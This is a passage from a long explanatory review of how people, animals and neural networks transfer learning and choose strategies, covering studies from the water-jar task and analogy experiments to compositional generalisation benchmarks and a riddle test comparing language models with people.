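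What people learn during the practice is less clear. One person may memorise "B minus A minus two Cs", while another may learn to start with the biggest jar and pour off the excess. Sovansky Winter and Ohlsson, in *Strategy Specificity as a Predictor of Mental Set on the Water Jar Task*, identified several common strategies and found that how stuck people became was related to how specific their strategy was. Two people who write down the same formula may therefore differ in how easily they can switch to another method.

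People solving the water-jar problems get no feedback showing that they should change their method. Psychologists use a card-sorting test to study perseverative errors, in which people keep using a rule after feedback has shown that it no longer holds. Researchers have since adapted the test for AI models.

### How far learning carries over

Luchins's participants overused a method they had learned. People also fail to use methods they have just learned, as Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak showed in experiments published in 1980 and 1983. Gick and Holyoak asked people how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays when any ray strong enough to kill it would also kill the healthy tissue in its path. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

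Only about 10% of people found this solution unaided. Others first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. A large force would set off the mines on the roads to it, so he splits his army into small groups that approach by different roads and arrive together. About 30% of the people who read this story solved the tumour problem. When the researchers also told them that the story might help, about 75% did.

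The hint gave no information about rays or how to use the story. It helped so many people because they already remembered the story and could apply it, but hadn't thought to use it. In these experiments, people therefore failed to transfer mostly because they didn't select the story. About a quarter still missed the solution after the hint, so applying the story was not trivial either.

The experiment may have made people look worse at transfer than they are, because the researchers presented the story as a separate exercise and people had little reason to connect a medical problem with a military one. But people had also encountered the useful story only minutes earlier, an advantage they rarely have outside the laboratory. Gick and Holyoak found that people transferred the idea more often after comparing two different stories with the same solution, probably because the comparison drew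 attention to what the stories had in common.

The radiation problem tests whether people can carry over one idea. Companies that sell brain-training games have made the more ambitious claim that practice makes people better at thinking in general. In *Putting Brain Training to the Test* (2010), Adrian Owen and colleagues tested this claim with 11,430 adults. For six weeks, one group practised reasoning, planning and problem-solving games. A second group practised a wider mixture of memory, attention, spatial and arithmetic games, much like the commercial products. A control group used the internet to look up answers to obscure questions.

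Both training groups got better at the games they practised. But on separate tests of reasoning and memory, they improved about as little as the control group, even when the tests resembled the games. People who trained more often improved hardly any more on these tests. Most people practised for only a few hours in total, so the trial can't rule out broader effects from years of schooling or work. It is still strong evidence that a moderate amount of varied practice doesn't improve thinking in general.

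Task switching may be slightly more trainable. In *Training and transfer effects in task switching*, Minear and Shah (2008) had people practise switching and then tested them on unpractised tasks. Their mixing costs fell on the new tasks, but their switch costs did not consistently improve. The practice had apparently helped them keep two tasks in mind, but not change from one to the other.

If far transfer is weak in people, a model that fails to apply what it has learned to a very different task isn't necessarily worse than people. People have a clearer advantage when someone explains a new task to them. In experiments on rapid instructed task learning, researchers combine familiar stimuli, rules and responses into tasks that the participants have never done. For example, participants might be told to press a left-hand key if two objects are the same colour, when they have used each part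 of that instruction before but only in other tasks. According to *Cognitive Control*, a review of how people direct their thinking towards goals, people can respond correctly even on their first attempt at a new combination.

### A brain network for difficult tasks

This flexibility may arise because many tasks use the same parts of the brain. Certain regions in the frontal and parietal lobes become more active as almost any task gets harder. The neuroscientist John Duncan named them the multiple-demand network. Evelina Fedorenko, Duncan and Nancy Kanwisher (2013) scanned people during seven kinds of task, including arithmetic, remembering locations and suppressing a habitual response. The same regions tended to respond more to the harder version of each task.

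Brain damage gives some evidence that a task depends on these regions, which scans alone can't show. Alexandra Woolgar and colleagues (2010) found that patients with more damage to the network did worse on tests of reasoning about unfamiliar problems, while damage elsewhere predicted much less.

This makes the network a plausible place to look for strategy selection, but it could be doing something simpler, such as keeping attention on the task. Each point in a scan also averages the activity of many neurons, so two tasks can activate the same spot while relying on different cells. To find out whether the brain selects between methods, researchers need to look for activity that changes with the reasons for choosing one method over another.

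### Deciding which kind of learning to trust

Sang Wan Lee, Shinsuke Shimojo and John O'Doherty (2014) looked for such activity while people chose between two kinds of learning. In model-free learning, people repeat whatever has paid off before. In model-based learning, they learn what leads to what and plan ahead. Commuters use model-free learning when they take the same turning every morning because it has always been quick, and model-based learning when they hear about roadworks and work out another route from a mental map.

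Lee and his co-authors proposed that the brain gives more control to whichever system has recently predicted better. If the commuter's map has been wrong at three of the last four junctions, while the usual turnings have taken about as long as expected, habit should gain influence. The researchers scanned people's brains while they made pairs of choices that led to rewards, and varied how predictable the results were. Activity in two parts of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, tracked the estimated reliability of both systems. When planning was more reliable, these areas also seemed to reduce the influence of a region involved in habits.

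A later experiment from O'Doherty's group suggests that not everyone chooses in this way. In *Heterogeneity in strategy use during arbitration between experiential and observational learning*, Charpentier, Wu and colleagues (2024) asked 619 people online to choose repeatedly between an orange and a blue token, one of which was more likely to earn points. Participants could learn from their own results and from watching another player, who knew which colour was better but had to choose between two boxes that did not always contain the expected token.

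When the two sources disagreed, people on average followed each about half the time. They relied more on the other player when the boxes had recently behaved consistently, and more on their own results when those had been consistent. This fits the idea that people trust whichever source is more reliable. But when the researchers fitted models to each person separately, only some people changed their reliance as the theory predicts. Others used a fixed mixture of the two sources, relied on one throughout, or followed an irrelevant rule such as always preferring one colour. The task was also hard, with people choosing the better token only about 60% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%.

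Both experiments began with a model that contained two systems and a rule for weighting them. In Lee's experiment, the researchers then looked for brain activity that matched the model's calculations. A match is evidence that the brain tracks something like reliability, but it doesn't show that there are two separate systems to choose between, let alone that the brain stores separate heuristics such as take-the-best.

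*Neural Underpinnings of Decision Strategy Selection* (Wichary and Smolen, 2016) describes how a single process could look like a choice between heuristics. In this model, people always add up the weighted cues. Stress or excitement increases the differences between the weights, and when the differences are large enough, the most important cue outweighs all the others combined.

Weighted adding favoured car B by 5 to 4 for the buyer comparing two used cars. Suppose, for illustration, that stress squares each weight. Mileage, the only cue in car A's favour, then counts for 16 and the other two cues for 9 and 4, so car A wins by 16 to 13. The buyer now chooses the car that take-the-best favours, but has added up every cue both times.

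An earlier experiment by Wichary and his colleagues gives some support to the model's starting point. People aroused by unpleasant pictures looked at less information, paid more attention to the most important cue and used simpler strategies. But a toolbox theory could also explain this if people under stress choose simpler strategies. Wichary and Smolen accept that behaviour alone can't show which explanation is right, so they want models that also predict brain activity. Even then, if activity in the prefrontal cortex rises when people use more cues, it could mean that they have chosen a more demanding strategy or that they are doing more of the same thing.

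### Tasks built from shared parts

Another possible explanation for flexibility is that the brain reuses parts of one task in another. In *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025) recorded from individual neurons in two monkeys that had learned three related tasks. In each task, the monkey saw a coloured shape and answered by looking at one of four targets.

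| Task | What the monkey judged | Where it looked to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Shape task | Shape | Upper left or lower right |
| Combined task | Colour | Upper left or lower right |
| Colour task | Colour | Upper right or lower left |

The combined task uses the same judgement as the colour task and the same pair of targets as the shape task. If the brain builds tasks from parts, it should represent colour with similar activity in the colour and combined tasks, and the answer with similar activity in the shape and combined tasks.

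To test this, the researchers trained a program to tell from the neurons' activity during the colour task whether the monkey was seeing red or green. Without retraining, the program also identified the colour more often than chance in recordings from the combined task. Since the monkeys had to look in different directions in the two tasks, the program can't have been picking up the eye movement. A similar test showed that the shape task and the combined task shared a pattern of activity for the answer.

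In the combined task, the shared colour pattern appeared about 63 milliseconds before the shared answer pattern, and a stronger colour pattern predicted a stronger answer pattern. The colour pattern did not predict movement towards the two targets that this task didn't use. The brain seems to have connected the same colour information to different answers, depending on the task.

The monkeys had to discover when the task had changed. They recognised the colour task easily because no other task used its pair of targets, and they were about 85% correct by trial 15. They took longer to tell the other two tasks apart, and in the shape task they were correct 47% of the time at trial 15 and 71% at trial 75. When the combined task followed a block of the shape task, the colour pattern grew slightly stronger and the shape pattern slightly weaker as the monkeys worked out which task they were in.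 The program's accuracy at identifying colour rose from 64% to 69%, and its accuracy for shape fell from 53% to 49% (guessing would give 50%).

This is better evidence of reuse than a scan showing that two tasks activate the same region, because the same pattern across neurons carried the same information in different tasks. The colour pattern carried over most clearly in the lateral prefrontal cortex, less well in several other areas, and not detectably in the striatum, a deeper structure involved in learning from rewards.

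The monkeys had also trained on all three tasks for months. The experiment shows how a brain can arrange tasks it knows well, but the monkeys never faced a new combination of familiar parts, as people do when they follow new instructions. Their brains kept sharing patterns between tasks, even though so much training might have been expected to give each task its own pattern to prevent confusion. Tafazoli and colleagues leave open whether this sharing helps animals learn new tasks.

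Two other lines of research come closer to testing performance on new tasks. *Neural representation of action symbols in primate frontal cortex* reports that monkeys trained to trace pictures on a touchscreen could combine learned strokes into new sequences, and locates a code for the strokes in a brain area that helps plan movements. Researchers have also repeated the test with the decoding program in people, using brain scans. According to *Cognitive Control*, programs trained to identify the parts of a task from prefrontal activity worked for both familiar and new combinations of those parts. People with stronger patterns of this kind also tended to perform better, although this doesn't show that the patterns were the cause.

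### What networks trained on many tasks develop

Researchers can record every unit in an artificial network, switch off any group of units and control all of the training, none of which they can do with a person. Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues (2019) trained a single small network on twenty tasks of the kind neuroscientists give to monkeys. Most involved remembering, comparing or responding to simple stimuli, and a separate input specified the task.

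Nobody designed the network to have specialised parts, but groups of units came to specialise in different operations. Switching off one group damaged the tasks that needed its operation and largely spared the others. The inputs that specified the tasks could also combine almost like sums. In one task, "go", the network had to point towards a stimulus. In "anti", it had to point the opposite way, and in "delayed go", it had to wait until the stimulus had gone. The researchers gave the network this combination of inputs:

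anti + (delayed go − go)

The bracket removes the pointing from "delayed go", leaving roughly the waiting. With this input, the network waited and then pointed the opposite way. It had already practised that task using the task's own input, so the result shows that the network had organised its tasks from common parts, but is weaker evidence of whether it could learn a new one.

Laura Driscoll, Krishna Shenoy and David Sussillo (2024) investigated what such parts consist of. They found recurring patterns in how a network's activity changes over time, which they called dynamical motifs. In one motif, the network's activity can settle at any point on a ring, where each point stands for a direction, and it stays there after the stimulus has disappeared. The network used the same ring for different tasks that required it to remember a direction. When the researchers switched off the units that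 supported a motif, the network did worse on the tasks that relied on it.

Networks don't share everything between tasks, though. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* trained 20 networks to make five kinds of choice between options. Four of the tasks needed similar calculations and used largely overlapping patterns of activity, although the one with three options needed an extra dimension for the third. The fifth task presented the options one after another, so the networks had to remember the first while waiting for the second, and they used an almost entirely separate pattern for it.

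Such networks reuse parts, as the monkeys' brains do, but the brain may not have learned to do so in the same way. The designers chose tasks that share many components and trained the networks extensively on each. A network that reuses parts also isn't necessarily choosing among heuristics, since an input usually specifies the task in these experiments.

Driscoll and her co-authors tested how networks already trained on some tasks learned a new one. The networks learned it faster if they could reuse motifs they already had. For example, a network that had learned to remember a direction did not have to learn this again for another task that required it. This is a form of transfer, and it depends on whether the earlier tasks taught the parts that the new one needs.

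## What theory and small trained models say about learning new tasks

Learning theory describes when a learner can rely on earlier tasks to help with a new one, as they helped Driscoll's networks. Researchers have also trained small networks from scratch on tasks they designed, so they know exactly what training each network has had.

### No learner is good at everything

Under the no-free-lunch theorem, every learner averages exactly 50% accuracy on unseen cases in problems with two possible answers, if all possible problems count equally (*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, 2023). For example, suppose a learner has seen the correct labels, true or false, for eight of the numbers from 1 to 10 and must guess the other two. Those two numbers can be labelled in four ways. Whatever the learner guesses, it gets both right under one labelling, one right under two and neither right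 under one, which averages 50%.

The theorem also applies to rules for choosing a method. A sensible rule is to test several methods on past cases they weren't trained on and keep the one that does best. David Wolpert, who proved the theorem, compares this in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) with the perverse rule of keeping the method that does worst. Over all possible problems, the two rules do equally well. Payne and his co-authors found that no single heuristic did well in all their conditions, and over all possible problems no rule for selecting heuristics does well either.

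This doesn't make all learners equally good in practice. Nearly all the problems the theorem counts are patternless lists of answers, which nobody needs to predict. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, argue that a general preference for simple explanations is enough for problems with some structure. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) rejects the conclusion that all learning algorithms equally lack justification. The theorem does imply that anyone who learns from data alone needs an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some of the conclusions that fit the data over others. Designers can build this bias in, but a learner may also acquire it by practising other tasks.

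### What practice on many tasks guarantees

*A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Jonathan Baxter, 2000) gives conditions under which a learner can acquire a useful bias. In Baxter's model, the learner is given tasks drawn at random from an environment in which some tasks are more common than others. Its bias is the set of solutions it will consider. A learner that reads handwriting might consider only solutions that ignore small rotations, because tilting any letter slightly doesn't change which letter it is. With a smaller set, the learner needs fewer examples to find the best solution in it, but the set is useless if it contains no good solution.

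The learner practises n tasks and looks for a bias that suits all of them. Baxter proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

er_Q(H) ≤ êr_z(H) + ε

The left side is the average error on new tasks from Q, and êr_z(H) is the average error on the practice examples. Both assume that the learner finds the best solution in H for each task. The margin ε is how much worse the new tasks may turn out. The result holds if the learner has enough examples of each task and if

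n ≥ (256 ÷ ε²) × log(8C ÷ δ)

where C measures how varied the available biases are. If a learner chooses among 1,000 biases, C is at most 1,000. For a margin of 0.1 and 95% confidence, about 307,000 practice tasks are then enough. With a million biases to choose from, the number rises only to about 484,000, but halving the margin requires roughly four times as many tasks. These numbers are sufficient rather than necessary, and a real learner may need far fewer.

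Practising many related tasks can also reduce the number of examples needed for each. Baxter showed that when a neural network learns features its tasks share, this number scales roughly as a + b/n, where n is the number of tasks, a is the number of examples needed by a learner that already has the right features, and b is the number of extra examples needed to find them. If a is 20 and b is 10,000, a learner with ten tasks needs 1,020 examples of each, while one with 1,000 tasks needs 30. In an experiment Baxter describes, a program learned from 400 Japanese characters how to measure the similarity between characters, then used that measure to learn 2,600 others.

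The guarantee requires the new tasks to come from the same environment as the practice tasks. Japanese characters meet this condition reasonably well, because the 2,600 new ones use the same kinds of stroke as the 400 old ones. The guarantee would not cover photographs of faces. It also applies only to the average error across new tasks, so if that average is 5%, as many as one task in ten could still have an error of 50%.

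Amodei and Sutskever could both accept Baxter's theorem, because they disagree about whether real work meets its condition that new tasks come from the same environment as the training tasks. If developers train a model on a fair sample of everything people do, an unfamiliar office task comes from that environment, and Amodei has good reason to expect success. If they train it mainly on competition problems and tasks that resemble published tests, office work comes from a different environment, and the theorem doesn't apply, however many competition problems they add. Examining a single office task can't show whether the condition is met, because that depends on how developers chose the training tasks.

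### How many tasks are enough

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, measured how many tasks a network needs in a case simple enough that the ideal answers can be calculated. They trained transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, on a task like Amodei's house-price example. In terms of that example, each city has eight hidden weights, and a house's price is the sum of eight facts about it, each multiplied by the city's weight for that fact, plus random noise. The prompt gives up to 16 houses from one city, and the model has to predict prices by in-context learning.

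The researchers varied the number of cities in training and compared the model with two ideal methods. One is the best possible method if the training cities are the only ones that exist. It estimates a city's weights, w, as an average of the weights it knows:

estimated w = Σ pᵢwᵢ, where pᵢ is proportional to exp(−Eᵢ ÷ 2σ²)

Here Eᵢ is the total squared error that city i's weights would make on the houses in the prompt, and σ² is the variance of the noise. Cities that fit the prompt well therefore count for much more than cities that fit it badly. The other method, ridge regression, allows for any weights at all but treats small ones as more likely:

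estimated w = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

where X contains the facts about the houses in the prompt, y their prices, and I is the identity matrix.

A made-up example with one weight per city shows the difference. Suppose training included only two cities, with weights of 1 and 3, and the new city has a weight of 2.5. Each house in the prompt has a size of 1 and a price of 2.5, and σ² is 0.25, as in the experiment.

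| Houses in the prompt | Estimate from known cities | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.96 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 2.35 |
| 16 | 3.00 | 2.46 |

With more houses, the known-cities method settles on the wrong city, while ridge regression approaches the right answer. But if the new city's weight had been 3, the known-cities method would have been almost exactly right after one house, while ridge regression would have estimated only 2.4.

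With up to about 64 training cities, the transformer behaved like the known-cities method, doing as well as possible on cities from its training and badly on new ones. With more cities, it came closer to ridge regression. The effect of adding examples from the same cities changed at a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 cities. Below the threshold, more examples made the model rely more on the cities it knew, while above it they made the model better at new ones.

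This is surprising because the known-cities method gives the lowest possible training error for any number of cities. A model that uses ridge regression therefore fits its training data less well than it could, and does better on new cities as a result. Smaller transformers had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 cities. Small models trained on too few cities came close to ridge regression early on, then moved away from it as training continued. Sutskever's student who practises for 10,000 hours could have a similar problem if most of those hours go on the same few kinds of question.

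The number of cities needed roughly doubled each time the researchers doubled the number of weights, from 8 to 16 and then to 32, even though the range of possible cities grows exponentially. This is encouraging for Amodei's view, because a model doesn't have to see anything close to every task. But the experiment meets Baxter's condition exactly, because the training and test cities had weights from the same bell-shaped distribution. Every new city still required the model to multiply and add. Raventós and colleagues also point out that it is unclear how to divide ordinary text into tasks and count them, so nobody can calculate whether a language model is above such a threshold.

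### The systematicity argument

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks can't explain how people think. Anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John", a property they called systematicity. They explained it by proposing that thoughts have parts, which the mind combines according to rules, so anyone who can form one of these thoughts can form the other. In their view, a network that learns by association could learn one sentence without the other. Some networks might learn both, but only because of the examples they happened to get, so the design of the network wouldn't explain why people always understand both.

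In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) tested this argument with an experiment. They created SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands made from 13 words, each with one correct sequence of actions. For example, "jump left" means turning left and then jumping, and "jump thrice" means jumping three times. They trained recurrent networks, then the leading type of network for machine translation, and tried 180 designs on each of several tests.

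| Test commands | Best design for this test | Best design overall |
|---|---|---|
| Random fifth of all commands | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Commands needing longer action sequences than in training | 20.8% | 13.8% |
| New combinations with "turn left" | 90.3% | 90.0% |
| New combinations with "jump" | 1.2% | 0.08% |

In the "jump" test, the networks practised "jump" many times, but only on its own. They also practised every command that used "walk", "run" or "look". They then almost always failed to carry out commands such as "jump twice". They did much better with "turn left" because they had seen that action in many sequences, as part of other commands such as "walk left".

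Even when networks succeeded with "turn left", they did not seem to be following rules. One network correctly carried out "jump right and turn left twice" but failed at "jump right and turn left". A learner that had found the rule for "twice" would not have needed to train on any combinations with "jump", but the networks did. When the researchers added eight different combinations to the training, the best network got 38.3% of the remaining ones right, and with 32 it got 88.4%.

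*Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports that convolutional networks did better than the recurrent ones but still made unsystematic errors. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) describes a network that processed word order separately from word meaning and did substantially better. But a network designed to suit SCAN already contains part of the solution, and Chollet objected to this in systems whose skill comes from their developers.

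The "jump" test may also have been unfair. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) describes it as an extreme distribution shift, because the training data systematically leave out the commands used in the test. If tasks are strings of words, the new commands come from a different environment and Baxter's guarantee doesn't apply. But if the task is to apply rules such as "do x, then do x again", the training and test commands are much alike, as Lake and Baroni pointed out. Whether a new task resembles the old ones therefore depends partly on how the learner represents them.

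People would probably have found the test easy, but an English speaker already knows that "jump" is a verb like "walk". The networks had only SCAN to learn from, and Lake and Baroni acknowledged that the networks might have lacked evidence that the two were the same sort of action. In Chollet's terms, people would have had better priors, so their success would not have shown that they learn more efficiently. Their performance is also an assumption, because the experiment didn't include any people.

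### Training a network to combine parts

Lake and Baroni had suggested that networks might discover general rules if they had to learn many small languages with similar rules. They tried this in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), using a method called meta-learning for compositionality. Meta-learning means training a network on many learning problems so that it gets better at learning. If the meaning of "dax" changes from one problem to the next, memorising it doesn't help. The network has to work out the meaning from the examples it receives and combine it with the meanings of the other words.

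This time the researchers compared seven models directly with people. Models based on explicit rules were perfectly systematic but too rigid, while ordinary neural networks were flexible but unsystematic. Only the network trained by meta-learning showed both the systematicity and the flexibility that Lake and Baroni saw in people's answers. Its architecture was standard, so the improvement came from its training. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports a related experiment in which a meta-trained network could handle combinations of colours and animals that were missing from its examples. Like people, it did better when similar trials came in blocks than when trials were mixed.

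These results refute the claim that neural networks can't be systematic, but not all of Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument. Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to explain why people are systematic, and the results don't show how people get the equivalent of the network's special training. The network had practised many problems that required combining parts, and the test problems were of the same kind, so they met Baxter's condition. It had learned how to learn small languages like the ones it trained on, which is much narrower than learning any new task.

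### Whether scale alone is enough

The developers of large models mostly rely on broad training and scaling rather than exercises designed to teach composition. Earlier research on whether this would be enough gave mixed results. *-CFQ* (2020) found that combining known parts in new ways remained difficult at every training size it tested, although more data kept helping. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes an experiment in which larger language models did no better than smaller ones, or even did worse, after further training on the task. Larger models did do better when they learned the task from examples in the prompt, but smaller models with further training still beat them.

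Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, found more encouraging results in networks with no special design for combining parts. Each task combined a few modules, which were sets of weights added together in different proportions. The networks trained on some combinations and were tested on others. They generalised better with more training tasks, and making the networks larger also helped if there were enough tasks. In a version with 16 modules and up to three per task, networks accounted for 95% to 100% of the variation in the correct answers on new combinations. This was true whether they received the task in words, as examples or in one of several codes.

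They also proved that a network can perform every combination without memorising each one. Doubling the number of modules from 16 to 32 raises the number of ways to choose three of them from 560 to 4,960, but it at most roughly doubles the number of units the proof requires. Learning the parts therefore takes far fewer units than storing all the combinations. However, the proof shows only that such a network exists, not that training will find it.

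The networks failed when their training left out a module, and did worse when some modules were rare. They also failed when one group of modules never appeared with the rest. Suppose a shopper has seen fruit baskets priced in one currency and vegetable boxes priced in another, but never a mixed basket. The shopper may know the price of every item but can't add up a mixed basket without the exchange rate. Redhardt and colleagues proved that no learner can be sure of the right answer in such a case, because different rules fit the training data equally well. SCAN's "jump" test has a similar gap, since "jump" never appeared with any other word in training.

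More data therefore helps if it adds new combinations, but may not help if it repeats old ones. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, found the same for models that recognise images, attributing success to the diversity of the data rather than its quantity. For example, in *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025), a robot learned to follow commands made from a verb, an adjective and a noun, training on a third of the possible combinations. With 180 combinations it succeeded on 85.1% of the new ones, but with 48 on only 29%, although it did equally well in both cases on the commands it had practised.

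Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, found that some apparent successes at generalising depend on new combinations that are equivalent to ones the model was trained on. They trained small transformers to apply chains of functions to strings of letters. One function finds the most frequent letter, one puts letters in alphabetical order and one keeps only the vowels. Applied to "banana", finding the most frequent letter gives "a", and sorting it and then keeping the vowels still gives "a", as does doing those last two steps in the opposite order. Training a model on one of these chains therefore in effect trains it on the other.

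When the test included many such duplicates, models trained only on final answers answered correctly up to about 80% of the time. To remove the duplicates, the researchers used functions that replaced each letter with another according to a random table, so that different chains gave different results. The same type of model then got every new chain wrong, even chains of only two functions. Models trained to write out the result of each step scored nearly 100%, but they did worse when functions appeared in positions that had been rare in training, or when chains were much longer or shorter than those in training.

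Redhardt's networks succeeded without writing out any steps, while these transformers failed. The reason is more likely to be how the tasks' parts combine than the size of the models, since Pruthi and colleagues found similar trends in larger transformers. Redhardt's tasks add their modules together, so each module makes a similar contribution whatever the others are. In a chain of random tables, a table's contribution depends entirely on the letter the previous table produced. In *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (2024), Lippl and Stachenfeld show how much this difference matters for very simple models, which can only add up a separate value for each part and so can't learn any rule in which one part changes the effect of another.

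### From small models to large ones

One success in a small model can disprove a claim that neural networks can never do something, but a failure proves much less about large models. The SCAN networks had at most two layers and were trained only on SCAN, while a large language model's training data probably included "jump twice" and thousands of similar phrases. Because of that exposure, a large model's success on SCAN would be poor evidence that it can use a word it has only seen alone.

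The threshold of about 16,000 to 33,000 cities also can't be converted into a number of tasks that a language model needs, because it changed with the size of the model, the number of weights per city and details of the training method. The more useful finding is that adding variety and adding repetition can have opposite effects. Researchers can look for this in large models without knowing where the threshold is.

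Failures caused by missing information are the most likely to occur in models of any size. If the training data never show how two groups of parts combine, a larger network can't learn this from those data, though it may have learned it from other data. Pruthi and her co-authors also found signs of the duplicate problem in Llama 3-8B, a pre-trained language model with 8 billion parameters. They trained it further to predict the output of computer programs. Its accuracy rose substantially when the training included different programs that did the same job as those in the test, but only slightly when it didn't. The researchers could not control for every other difference between the programs, so duplicates may not fully explain the result.

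Giving small and large models the same tasks shows more directly what the small ones can predict about the large ones. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) does this with small transformers trained from scratch and five large pre-trained models, increasing the input length from 8 to 128 items. It counts a task as solved by the large models if any of the five exceeds 90% accuracy at the greatest length. This is a reasonable way to find out what is possible, but a poor guide to how often a typical large model would succeed.

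Most of these experiments don't require the model to choose a strategy. A SCAN command specifies which actions to take, and Redhardt's networks received a full description of each task. By contrast, people solving the hot cake problem had to work out that they should think about what mittens do. Raventós's transformers came closer to this, because they had to infer each city's weights from examples, but the same method, ridge regression, suited every new city.

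## Tests of whether models pick the right strategy

Testing whether a model can choose a strategy requires problems it could approach in more than one way, where a bad choice leads to wrong answers or wasted effort. Psychologists designed such problems for people long ago, and researchers have adapted several of them for large language models. On one of these tests, some researchers found that models did far worse than people, while others found that they did better.

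### Riddles with the trick removed

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) alters a riddle about a cowboy who rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. This is possible because his horse is named Sunday. The paper changes one word so that the cowboy rides out on Monday. The new version still sounds like a riddle, but it has no trick, since Monday is the day after Sunday.

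They collected 30 riddles from the internet and wrote a copy of each that kept most of the wording but removed the trick.

| Riddle | Answer | Change in the copy | Answer to the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six people each take one of the six eggs in a basket. How can one egg still be in it? | The last person took the basket too | Only five people take an egg | One egg is left over |
| What do you call a fly without wings? | A walk | The fly has wings | A fly |
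| Which room is safest: one on fire, one with an assassin, or one with a lion that hasn't eaten in three years? | The lion's | The first room is empty | The empty room |

A solver who expects a trick in everything that sounds like a riddle will do well on the riddles and badly on the copies, while one who takes everything literally will do the opposite. To do well on both, a solver has to choose an approach based on the content of each problem.

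Fascendini and her co-authors gave all 60 problems to nine models, ten times each, and asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. A hundred people recruited through Princeton University each answered three riddles and three copies on paper, with no time limit.

| | Riddles | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |
| Average of the nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |
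| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |

Scores varied widely around the average. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than people on both kinds of problem, while the other eight models averaged about 46% on the copies. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best model on the riddles and the worst on the copies.

The researchers also classified each answer as literal or as inventive, meaning that it relied on a trick or an unusual reading. People gave inventive answers to 63% of riddles and 12% of copies, a difference of about 52 percentage points. Models gave them to 83% of riddles and 50% of copies, a difference of about 33 points. Most models therefore responded to the problems' content less than people did, but they did respond to it, since a model that responded only to the riddle-like style would have been equally inventive on both. Fascendini and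 colleagues go too far in concluding that models don't evaluate a problem's content to decide whether it needs a trick.

The types of error can't show that people choose their approach better than models do, because the figures for models and people come from different problems. Models had looked for a trick in 90.8% of their errors on the copies, whereas people had taken the riddle literally in only 57.6% of their errors on the riddles. A copy is easy once you take it literally, so almost any error on it has to come from looking for a trick. With a real riddle, you can know that there is a trick and still not find it.

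### Remembering the original

The riddles came from the internet, so many of them were probably in the models' training data. To check, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of each riddle's words and asked it to continue word for word. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the 30 riddles almost exactly, while Qwen3.5 reproduced only one. All nine models could complete a well-known riddle about an echo, which speaks without a mouth and hears without ears.

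Models that remembered more riddles also solved more of them. But a model that remembered a riddle well was less likely to get its altered copy right. If a model with average memory of a riddle had a 50% chance of solving the copy, one that remembered the riddle one standard deviation better would have had about a 43% chance. People made a similar mistake in Luchins's water-jar experiment, when they kept using a practised formula on a problem it didn't solve.

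This effect is too small to explain most of the models' errors. Qwen3.5 could recite hardly any of the riddles, but its score fell from 73.5% on them to 50.7% on the copies. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 remembered the same share of the riddles, but their scores on the copies were more than 50 points apart, so knowing the original answer evidently doesn't force a model to give it.

Memory also makes the comparison on the original riddles unfair to people. The researchers excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle, but they kept the models' answers to riddles the models could recite. The gap between 50.5% and 84.9% therefore partly reflects the difference between solving a riddle and remembering one. The copies are a better comparison because neither people nor models are likely to have seen them.

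### How far to trust the riddle scores

The researchers had planned to accept only one answer to each problem, but while scoring they found that some problems had other valid answers, which they accepted in their main results. For example, the cowboy could have arrived just after midnight on Sunday and left later that morning, regardless of his horse's name. Under the original plan, people would have scored 36.7% on the riddles instead of 50.5%, and 77.4% on the copies. Models did much worse on the copies than on the riddles under either scoring rule.

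Some of the problems are also doubtful. The researchers themselves classify the official answers to five of the riddles as literal, including "a sponge" for something that is full of holes but holds water. One altered copy keeps the original's trick. The original gives a sentence about a railway crossing, then asks whether you can spell "that" without any Rs, and the copy asks the same about Ts. The official answer to the copy still takes "that" to mean the word itself, although "no" is correct either way. Another copy asks how a boat filled with people could have more than one person on board, and this phrasing seems to suggest a catch. However, people saw the same wording and usually took the copies literally.

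Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the models' answers. It agreed closely with a person who independently scored 240 of them. But its instructions included whether each answer was to a riddle or a copy, and that the trick no longer applied in the copies. This may have influenced how it classified the models' approach in unclear cases.

One could also argue that it is reasonable for the models to expect a trick if nearly everything online that sounds like a riddle has one. Fascendini and her co-authors reply that, whatever we call this habit, the models still fail to check whether a trick is needed. In terms of rational metareasoning, these models act as if they chose an approach based only on how often it works on riddles in general, and not on how well it would work on the current problem. The problem did contain the information they needed, since a single changed word was often enough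 for people and Gemini 3.1 Pro to choose the right approach.

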